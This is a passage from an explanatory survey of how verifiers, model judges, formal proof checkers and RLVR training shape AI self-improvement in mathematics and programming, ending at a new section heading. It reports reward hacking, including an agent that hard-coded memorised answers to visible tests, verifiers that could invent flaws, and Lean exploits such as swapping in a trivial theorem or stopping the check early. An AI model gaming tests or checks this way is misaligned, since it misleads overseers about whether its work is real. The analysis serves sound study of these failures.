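Test suites cover more of a solution than an answer key does, but they leave gaps, and a system that searches for passing programs will tend to find them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would, without adding any requirements. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as

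Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden ones varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero, and longer searches did not reliably reduce them. One agent, asked to write a compiler, produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

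That program is clearly a case of reward hacking. Much of the rest of the gap may have a more ordinary cause, because an agent can make an honest attempt and still build features that fail to work together. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts specific exploits, such as reading leaked answers or changing a task's constraints, and reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Whatever the cause, the immediate result for the cycle is much the same, because training on programs that pass the visible tests would reinforce the bad ones too.

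### Models as judges of proofs

Mathematicians normally communicate through informal proofs, which are slow to check by hand. *First Proof* tests AI systems on research problems whose contributors had kept the solutions private. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that its second batch produced 39 submissions. Thirty experts reviewed them, two or three per submission. A cycle that generates thousands of proofs needs an automatic way to check them.

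Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested 20 models as judges. They planted errors, such as a lemma used without justification, in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, making 48 solutions that deserved marks from 0 to 7. Two human experts gave marks within one point of each other 85% of the time, but exactly the same mark only 58% of the time. No model agreed with the human marks as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Having a model defend each possible mark, and then running more checks on the uncertain ones, reduced the error by 14% compared with an earlier grading method.

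Judges do better when they have a correct proof to compare with. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave three cheap models a reference proof and a marking scheme. As a panel, they agreed with human pass or fail decisions about as well as leading models did, at between a quarter and a hundredth of the cost. When all three had to approve a proof, human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs the panel accepted. That figure would be lower on problems where correct proofs are rarer than in the benchmark. Open problems also have no reference proof to give the judges.

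No one knows in advance whether an open conjecture is true, and model judges can be bad at noticing that a statement is false. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem that asked for a proof of an "if and only if" claim that was false in one direction. When strong solvers found a counterexample, judges took marks off for not proving the claim. On a false claim in algebra, model judges rewarded invented proofs that human graders scored zero.

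### The generation–verification gap

The judges above mostly marked other models' work. If a model is to improve without outside help, it has to judge its own. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined a measure of how much this helps. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of a model f. A verifier g gives each of f's answers a score û_g, and a function w converts the score to a weight, for instance 1 for answers to keep and 0 for answers to discard. The generation–verification gap is

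gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f),

where f[w(û_g)] means f's answers after the weighting. When a model checks its own answers, f and g are the same.

In the paper's example, a model gives five answers to the question of how much a babysitter who charges $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Three are right, so its accuracy is 60%. It then checks the answers and keeps three, two of which are right. Accuracy among the kept answers is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points, even though the model discarded a right answer and kept a wrong one.

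A model that is right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also used a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the improvement still possible.

#### Model size and task

On school mathematics problems, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every checking method. They answered some questions correctly but could not identify which answers were correct. With the more stable checking methods, the relative gap rose with pretraining compute, perhaps in proportion to its logarithm.

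Models of different sizes also checked one another's answers. Checking by a Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 13.4 points for the smallest model, but by only 1.0 point for the 72-billion-parameter model. The larger model made fewer mistakes, and those it made were harder to spot, so a fixed verifier becomes less useful as the generator improves.

The task mattered as much as the model's size. On trivia questions, every gap was below one point, because a model that doesn't know a fact has no separate way to check it, whatever its size. The results on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles were more surprising. A program can easily check a grid, yet only the largest models gained from checking their own. Qwen-2 72B improved from 8.8% to about 26%. How easy a task is to verify therefore depends on the verifier as well as the task, which the usual statement of verifier's law leaves out.

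#### Repeated rounds

Song and colleagues then repeated the process, training each model after every round on the answers it had accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed for models of different sizes. Accuracy on a single attempt rose, but coverage over many attempts fell because the models' answers had become less varied. This probably happened because the models rejected rare right answers and settled on common wrong ones.

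The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier and checked each answer only once, so they do not set a limit for current systems. But they point to a problem that later work has to overcome, which is that checking stops helping unless a model's judgment improves along with its answers.

### Whether self-checking can keep up

One response is to use more computation for checking. In Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question and then judged them without an answer key. It checked each solution 50 times, for a total of 10,000 checks per question. In each check, it rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas, looked for errors and gave it a score. It then compared the best solutions directly if their scores were close.

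| Benchmark | Questions | Right with one attempt | Right with the most common of 200 answers | Right with self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, 124 of the 200 solutions answered 1, which was wrong, and only one gave the right answer, 601. The right one scored 98%, and no wrong answer scored above 76%.

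Checking also became more accurate as the model wrote more solutions. Among questions with at least one right solution, the chance of choosing a right one rose with the size of the sample, even though there were more wrong solutions to reject. The arithmetic of false positives assumed a verifier that only passes or fails each attempt, but here the model picked the solution with the highest score, so the two results don't conflict. A larger sample is more likely to include both an unusually clear right solution and an unusually persuasive wrong one. On these benchmarks the clear right solutions had the stronger effect, but each result comes from a single run.

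Newer models still often fail to pick out the right answers among their own attempts. In *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), Jain gave two models eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%. That was 36% of the possible improvement over a single attempt, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43% of its possible improvement.

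Jain calls this a structural ceiling on self-improvement and finds that it gets worse as models become more capable, because the stronger generator left more right answers unchosen. This trend is based on only two models, but its direction agrees with the results of Song and colleagues, who also found that the errors of better generators are harder to catch. An outside verifier from a stronger model raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3, but with 86 problems these changes amount to three problems and two. Self-checking did help in Jain's experiment, by about seven points, but it fell well short of what a perfect checker would have achieved.

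#### DeepSeekMath-V2

The most ambitious attempt to keep the verifier ahead is *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team began with 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The team then trained a verifier to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. The reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the mathematicians' score and s′ was the verifier's.

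Under this reward, the verifier could earn full reward when assessing a flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported flaws were real. The meta-verifier's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores stayed as accurate as before.

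The verifier then supplied rewards for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples of difficult proofs with reliable scores. The team produced these by spending more computation:

1. The verifier examines each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every report of a flaw several times, and the report counts only if most of those checks confirm it.
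3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no check finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets full marks. Uncertain cases go to an expert or are thrown away.

This works because it is easier to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out than to find it. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic procedure replaced human scoring entirely. The team spot-checked its scores and found that they agreed well with those of experts.

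For the hardest problems, the finished model kept a pool of proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own checks.

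Passing all 64 checks is strong evidence against some kinds of error but not others. If each independent check has a 10% chance of noticing an error, the error survives all 64 only about once in 850 cases. But if the model can't recognize that kind of error, it survives every time, and the automatic scoring would then train the next verifier to treat the proof as correct. Shao and colleagues ran only a few rounds, on competition problems that people had already solved, so their spot checks are weak evidence of how such mistakes would build up over many rounds.

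There is some evidence that self-checking also works on a smaller scale. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on answers it had generated and checked itself raised its score on the 2026 AIME by 10.0 points, and that the best results came from using the most candidates and checks.

### What a formal proof checker leaves open

A formal proof checker removes most of these difficulties. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Unless the kernel has a bug, f is zero, so no wrong proof will be accepted, however many a system submits.

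Formal checking gives certainty about the attempts that succeed, but it lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Someone must be able to state the problem with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, or with short additions to it. Proofs in Lean are also harder to produce than informal ones. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a Google DeepMind collection of research-level statements written in Lean, includes 2,923 that mathematicians have already settled, but only 42% of those have a known formal proof. Running an agent on one problem from the collection can cost up to $100.

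#### Errors of translation

Lean certifies the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem anyone meant to prove. A translation can reverse an inequality or drop a condition, and Lean will accept the mistranslated statement as long as it is well formed.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations as well formed, but two model judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful to the original. People then reviewed every translation the judges had rejected and confirmed that about four in five were wrong.

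One of the statements was that if a nonempty set of matrices is closed under products and inverses, it contains the identity matrix. The textbook version was meant only for sets in which every matrix has an inverse. Mathlib defines an inverse for every matrix, for convenience, and sets it to zero where no true inverse exists. The formal translation was therefore false, even though the textbook statement was true, because the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the translation's conditions but does not contain the identity.

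Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected as unfaithful. The agent revised its text until Lean accepted it, and Lean doesn't check whether a translation preserves the original meaning.

Newer models translate much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, produced well-formed translations of about 95% of the statements. GPT-5.2, as judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by other models found real errors in only four. When nearly every translation is right, most rejections are the judge's mistakes. These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because the textbooks are public and the models may have seen them in training, and because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted.

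Research problems are harder to state than textbook exercises. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have corrected 291 faulty statements. An audit of 100 statements in one of its test sets found 14 that differed from the original. Seven were still reasonable problems and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving too little.

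Three in 100 is a low rate, but here too, errors at a low rate can outnumber real successes when those are rare. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open conjectures, and mistakes in 30 of the formal statements make them easy to prove. If it proves all 30 and 1% of the other 970, Lean will accept about 40 proofs, but three-quarters of them will prove something other than the intended conjecture.

#### Exploits and safeguards

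A prover can also pass a careless check without even proving the theorem in the file. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists several ways, including replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name, stopping the check before it reaches the theorem, and adding a false assumption. These are faults in the software around the kernel, and developers can fix them. *Formal Conjectures* allows only Lean's standard axioms and uses separate tools to guard against a prover that has tampered with its environment.

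Wrong statements are harder to guard against, because no program has access to what the author meant. Trying to prove a statement can help reveal that it is wrong. DeepMind regularly runs its AlphaProof system on the collection, and a proof or disproof that comes too easily often exposes a mistake in the statement. Repeated failure to find a proof can also be a warning. *AI4SLT* (2026) formalised part of statistical learning theory, and during that work three false target statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed ever larger rewrites of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples.

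Settling on the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps. When OpenAI announced its result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, its Lean proof used the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, changing only details such as notation. The collection's maintainers still manually inspect any proof of an open conjecture. They need to compare only the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem, which is usually far less work than refereeing the proof. They also don't have to repeat the comparison for each new attempt.

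## Training a model on its own checked solutions

Training a model on its own solutions that passed the verifier raises p, its chance of success on a single attempt. Without this training, a model that needed 1,000 attempts to solve one problem will need about as many for another of the same difficulty, however good the verifier is.

### Expert iteration and RLVR

Expert iteration works in rounds:

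1. The model makes many attempts at each problem in a set, often with a search procedure to guide it.
2. The verifier rejects the attempts that fail.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the attempts that passed, which makes each token in them more likely.
4. The improved model tries the remaining problems again, along with harder ones.

RLVR runs the same cycle in much smaller steps. The parameters change after every small batch of problems, and failed attempts influence training as well as successful ones. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024. For each problem, the model writes a group of G solutions. The verifier gives solution i a reward rᵢ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each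 solution.

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those of solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

If one solution in a group of eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are right, each right one gets +1 and each wrong one −1, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that the method also gives every step of a solution the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful solution gets as much credit as the decisive idea.

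When all eight solutions fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each solution is correct with probability p = 0.001, this happens in about 99% of groups. Developers can respond by using larger groups, easier problems or a better search.

#### From 1,000 attempts to three

Suppose a proof depends on three choices, such as which quantity to estimate, and the model makes each choice well 10% of the time. It then succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on its successes raises the chance of each good choice to 70%, the success rate rises to 0.7³, or about 34%, which is roughly one in three attempts.

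That improvement helps little on the original problem, which the developer has already solved, but it matters if the same kinds of choices come up elsewhere. A harder problem that requires six such choices would have taken a million attempts on average before training, and takes eight or nine afterwards. The developer can then add its solution to the training data for the next round. The model still cannot realistically solve a problem that requires a choice it almost never makes.

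### Search as a source of training data

This arithmetic suggests that a reasoning model may be most valuable to its developer as a source of training data for its successor. An answer found for a customer after a long search is useful once, but the developer can also cut the dead ends from that search and train the next model on the path that worked, so that it learns to reach the answer more directly. More search with a fixed model soon has diminishing returns, whereas a better model makes all later search more productive. A developer might therefore keep its most expensive model private, use it to generate solutions, and release smaller models trained on them.

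AlphaGo Zero is the precedent for this method. It trained on the results of its own search, but it only played Go, the game it had practised. If a reasoning model's skill does not carry over to different kinds of problems, training it on its own checked solutions could produce one large jump in benchmark scores and then little further improvement.

Copying successful transcripts also wastes some of the information that a verifier provides. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways to train a model that may write up to H tokens per problem. The model either copies n correct solutions from an expert or makes n attempts of its own and learns from a verifier's scores. A solution scores one point for each token left in the budget when it reaches the right answer, so quicker solutions score higher.

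In the worst case, copying provably falls short of the best achievable score by at least about H/√n. A simple method that uses the verifier falls short by at most about H/n. If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall from copying grows like √H, while the shortfall with a verifier stays roughly constant.

The theorem requires the base model (the model before this training) to produce correct solutions of widely varying quality and to have a reasonable chance of producing one somewhat better than its own average. A model trained to copy solutions then has to imitate the whole range, including the long detours, while a model trained with scores can learn which attempts are worth repeating. Fine-tuning equally on all of a model's correct attempts doesn't provide this advantage, and Setlur and colleagues classify it as copying because it ignores which attempts were better. The proof shows that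 the gap exists for some base models, and their experiments with models of 3 to 32 billion parameters found the same pattern.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof is the closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero in mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter network, which takes as input the current state of a Lean proof, meaning what is known and what remains to be shown. The network suggests several tactics, which are commands that advance the proof, and estimates how many more steps the proof will take. A tree search tries the tactics in Lean and explores the promising branches. The system loses one point for each tactic, so it learns to favor short proofs.

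Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It then imitated about 300,000 individual proof steps from Mathlib, which people had written.
3. In the main stage, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted.

A language model had produced the 80 million statements by translating about 1 million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions. Translation errors do little harm in training, though they can invalidate a claim to have proved a famous theorem. A mistranslated statement is still precise, so Lean can check a proof or disproof of it, and either is equally good for practice.

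The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Over that time AlphaProof settled a growing share of its training problems and improved steadily on problems it had not trained on. The final version solved about 30% of past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 search steps per problem, while early versions could not reach 30% even with vastly more search.

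Once their system was trained, Hubert and colleagues could spend more compute on a problem by searching for longer or by using test-time reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning, the system generates many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before returning to the original.

| Method | Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
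|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Test-time training solved problems that 12 hours of search had not, but it used up to 1,000 times as much compute. On the IMO problems, each tenfold increase in compute added about four percentage points with search and about five with test-time training. Since nobody ran the search for 500 TPU-days, these results don't show how much of the extra gain came from training.

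At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved, after two to three days of test-time training on each. It did not solve the other two, which were both in combinatorics. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a separate language model proposed hundreds of candidate answers, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted.

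The main stage comes close to a scale-free gain. It depended on a great deal of human work, but all of it was done before the cycle began, and Lean could check any number of further proofs. The supply of problems limited further progress. By the end, only a fraction of the 80 million statements remained undecided, so the system would have learned less and less from running the same cycle for longer.

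### Learning from failed attempts

A cycle that learns only from successes discards most of its work. SOAR, a system for writing programs, also uses the failures. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested it on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. SOAR must find a Python program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply that program to a new grid.

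In SOAR, a language model writes 3,000 programs for each puzzle, then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the more promising ones using the errors they produced. Most of these programs are wrong, but every program that runs is a correct solution to a puzzle whose answers are the grids it produced. SOAR relabels failed programs as solutions to these new puzzles and trains the model on them, along with examples of successful repairs. It keeps at most 50 relabelled programs per original puzzle, half from the most accurate and half from the least accurate to preserve variety.

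The open models that Pourcel and colleagues used solved 1–2% of the test puzzles in one attempt. Search with the unchanged models raised this to 14–26%, depending on model size. After four rounds of training, the models scored another 10 to 19 percentage points higher with the same search. Further training on the test puzzles, without their answers, added 3 to 5 points, and the best result was 52%.

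The method relied on known answers to 400 training puzzles to identify successful repairs and to rank the failed programs. Relabelling itself needs no answer key, because running a program shows what it does. The main risk is that the relabelled puzzles are unlike the real ones, since even a program that shuffles colours arbitrarily counts as a correct solution to its relabelled puzzle.

### Does RLVR teach anything new?

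RLVR clearly makes models more likely to answer correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets them solve problems that the base model could not, or only "sharpens" the base model by making solutions it could already find more frequent. If it only sharpens, the base model's coverage limits how much the cycle can achieve, and the gains will run out as the trained model approaches that limit.

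#### The case for sharpening

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with versions trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

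A made-up example with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 60% | 0.01% | 30% | 51% |

Suppose a model often solves problem A but only occasionally solves problem B, using an unusual approach. Training on its solutions to A can make the model abandon that approach. Once its success rate on B has fallen far enough, almost every group of attempts at B fails, so training almost never reinforces the approach.

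Yue and colleagues checked several other explanations. Lucky guesses do not account for the result, since a base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest school problems it answered correctly. On an olympiad qualifying test, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its trained version solved. Making the trained model's output more random, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the loss. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this check covered only two problems.

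By contrast, distillation, which trained a small model on the reasoning of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, raised the small model's coverage at every number of attempts. The small model could evidently learn new approaches that RLVR had not led it to find.

Even if the base model sets a ceiling, these training runs ended far below it. Across six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points lower than the base model's pass@256, so sharpening alone could still bring large gains.

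#### The case for new abilities

The most direct 2026 test supports both sides. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary RLVR changed pass@256 by an average of −0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. A modified procedure raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. Each of its three rounds had these steps:

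1. The model makes 256 attempts at each problem, to find out which ones it solves rarely or never.
2. A teacher model writes worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the model trains on them.
3. Ordinary GRPO follows, on problems that are mostly hard but still give some successes.

Only sixty worked solutions led to this large improvement, which suggests that a very small outside contribution can restart a stalled cycle. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, however, so the result doesn't show that a model can extend its own coverage.

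Cai and colleagues also cite studies that reached more favourable conclusions about RLVR on its own, including one in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded coverage. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result. AlphaProof is another reason to doubt that the base model sets a fixed limit. Its final version solved a larger share of problems with 300 search steps than early versions did with any amount of search its designers tried. But AlphaProof used tree search, millions of varied problems and far more compute than these academic experiments, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference.

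#### What would decide it

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "new". Every base model would solve every problem given unlimited attempts, so it is more useful to compare models at a practical number of attempts, and 256 is rather few. A problem that a model fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of 1%, so solving it after training may still be sharpening.

A better test would start with problems that the base model had failed 100,000 times, which would put its success rate below about 0.003%. The model would then train on other problems without a teacher. If it then succeeded on even 1% of its attempts at the original problems, its success rate would have risen more than 300-fold, and "sharpening" would no longer be a useful description. The problems should require programs or formal proofs, so that guessing cannot succeed. A control group should spend the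 same compute on extra attempts with the base model.

To show scale-free gains, the experiment would also have to continue over many rounds. If each round lets the model solve some problems it couldn't solve before, those solutions provide new training data for the next round. If coverage shrinks from round to round, as it did in the runs that Yue and colleagues studied, training uses up the initial variety in the model's solutions, even if the verifier never makes a mistake.

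### Training without an outside check

Removing the verifier creates a more basic problem, because nothing then distinguishes a better model from a merely different one. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show this with a standard identity. Let Q be the distribution of texts that a model produces, and R that of a successor trained to predict them. The successor's expected loss is

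H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which training cannot change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. The loss is lowest when R equals Q. A successor that learns perfectly from its predecessor's unfiltered output is therefore an exact copy of it.

In practice the successor sees only a finite sample, and the copy gets worse. Define diversity as V = 1 − Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the probability of outcome i, so that V is zero when the model always produces the same thing. If each generation simply adopts the frequencies in N samples from the last, then on average

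V(next generation) = (1 − 1/N) × V(this generation).

With ten samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about seven generations, and with 1,000 samples, after about 700. Rare outcomes disappear first, because an outcome missing from one generation's sample can never come back. Researchers use the term model collapse for this kind of degeneration, in which models trained on earlier models' output lose rare cases and accumulate distortions.

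Keeping the original data in the training set can prevent a model that trains on its own output from collapsing, and so can a correction from outside. Zenil and colleagues show that the correction can shrink over time and still work, provided it doesn't shrink too fast. If successive generations take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on of their distribution from the true distribution, the initial error eventually vanishes, but if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains.

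#### Closed and verified loops compared

Zenil and colleagues also ran a small controlled experiment. Starting from the first eight digits of a sequence of zeros and ones, a program had to work out which of 11,250 simple rules had generated the sequence. The program then went through 14 updates under one of three conditions, and the researchers measured how well it predicted 64 further digits. They repeated this for 48 sequences.

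| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on further digits | Correct rule found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own current best guess | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value where the likeliest rules disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

The program that learned from its own guesses did little better than chance and hardly improved. But in all three conditions the program's chosen rule fitted every digit it had accepted, so this fit did not show whether the program was improving.

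The experiment is a clear illustration, but it is weak evidence about verifiers for language models. It used no language model, and its "verifier" supplied true digits, which count as new data because the program could not have computed them. This is more like taking measurements than checking proofs. The result was also nearly certain in advance, because one program received up to 14 new facts about the hidden rule and the other received none.

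#### When self-training works anyway

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which a model improved a great deal with no outside check on its answers. The researchers trained a language model with 14 million parameters on 2 million correct additions of numbers with up to 16 digits, written in reverse order to make carrying easier. In each later round, the model solved 50,000 problems that were one digit longer, then trained on its own answers, right or wrong, together with all the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. In a similar experiment, a model that had learned to copy strings of up to ten digits went on to copy strings of more than 120.

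The steps have to be small because errors accumulate. Going from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds, and a model that kept 99% of its accuracy in each round would end with 43% of its starting accuracy. Accumulated errors did severely reduce accuracy on harder tasks. When digits were written in the usual order, performance collapsed within ten rounds. On multiplication, a model trained on numbers of up to five digits solved only 13.7% of six-digit problems after seven rounds.

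Two simple filters solved this. Wrong answers tended to be too short because the model had skipped steps, so Lee and colleagues discarded unusually short answers. This kept accuracy above 98% for addition with up to 70 digits written in the usual order. For multiplication, they also trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. On problems with one five-digit and one six-digit number, this raised the accuracy of the training data from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, the models reached nearly perfect nine-digit multiplication by round 31.

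Agreement worked as a verifier because the copies made different mistakes but usually shared the right answers. It would have failed if they had all learned the same wrong rule. That also explains why Lee and colleagues' models improved while the closed loop in Zenil and colleagues' experiment did not. After 2 million correct examples, the addition model had largely learned the right rule and only had to extend it a little further each time. The eight digits of a sequence in Zenil and colleagues' experiment fit many rules, and a program that has chosen the wrong one can't detect the error by checking its own predictions.

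## Where new problems come from

AlphaProof had nearly run out of useful practice problems by the end of its training. To keep improving, a model needs new problems that suit its current ability.

### Problems at the right difficulty

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the model solves a problem with probability p. The reward then has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance is zero if the model always fails or always succeeds, and peaks at 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time.

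To see why the variance matters, imagine that training can adjust only one number θ, which sets the chance of success through p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A small increase in θ then raises p at the rate

dp/dθ = p(1 − p).

The same adjustment therefore raises p about 250 times as much for a problem with p = 0.5 as for one with p = 0.001. Real models have billions of parameters, but the same pattern appears when they are trained with GRPO. A group of eight attempts is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

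| Success rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Groups of eight with mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 57% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Training also changes where each problem falls in this table. Soon the model always solves a problem that it used to solve half the time, while a problem with p near zero stays there unless skills from other problems carry over. A fixed set can therefore stop being useful while many of its problems remain unsolved. Further progress requires a curriculum, a supply of problems whose difficulty rises with the model's ability. Self-play provides one automatically in Go, because the opponent improves along with the player. Mathematics has no opponent, so a person or a program has to write harder problems.

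### Hilton's two ingredients

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton (2025), in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, argued that vastly superhuman mathematical AI was a serious possibility within four to eight years. Hilton meant a system that could, within a couple of hours, formally prove or disprove any statement that a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. Two ingredients seemed sufficient, given enough scale:

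- **Automatic problem generation.** The problems must be varied enough to include most of the mathematics that interests people, and their difficulty must rise in small steps.
- **Reliable translation from informal to formal mathematics.** Hilton doubted that purely informal checking could keep up with stronger models, or that purely formal problems could reflect mathematicians' sense of what is interesting.

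Hilton argued that new problems are needed because a superhuman system must learn from solutions that no person could have produced, so a fixed human dataset is not enough. This is clearly true of answer keys and worked solutions, but less clearly true of problem statements, because people can pose problems they can't solve and Lean can check new proofs. A list of open conjectures could in principle take a model beyond the human level, but such a list is short, and most of the conjectures are so hard that a model would never solve them and so never learn from them. Hilton's conclusion still holds, but the main obstacle is the lack of a curriculum.

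The need for translation is more doubtful. A commenter suggested that models could instead learn to check informal proofs robustly, as mathematicians do. Hilton agreed this was possible in principle but expected machine learning systems to be less robust than people. He also thought training still depended on known answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, released later in 2025, is some evidence for the commenter's view, although it was trained on competition problems that people had already solved.

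In Hilton's view, the two ingredients had contributed little to the abilities of 2025 models and would matter more as models passed the human level. Hilton did not expect a sudden jump once both were available.

### Programs as a source of problems

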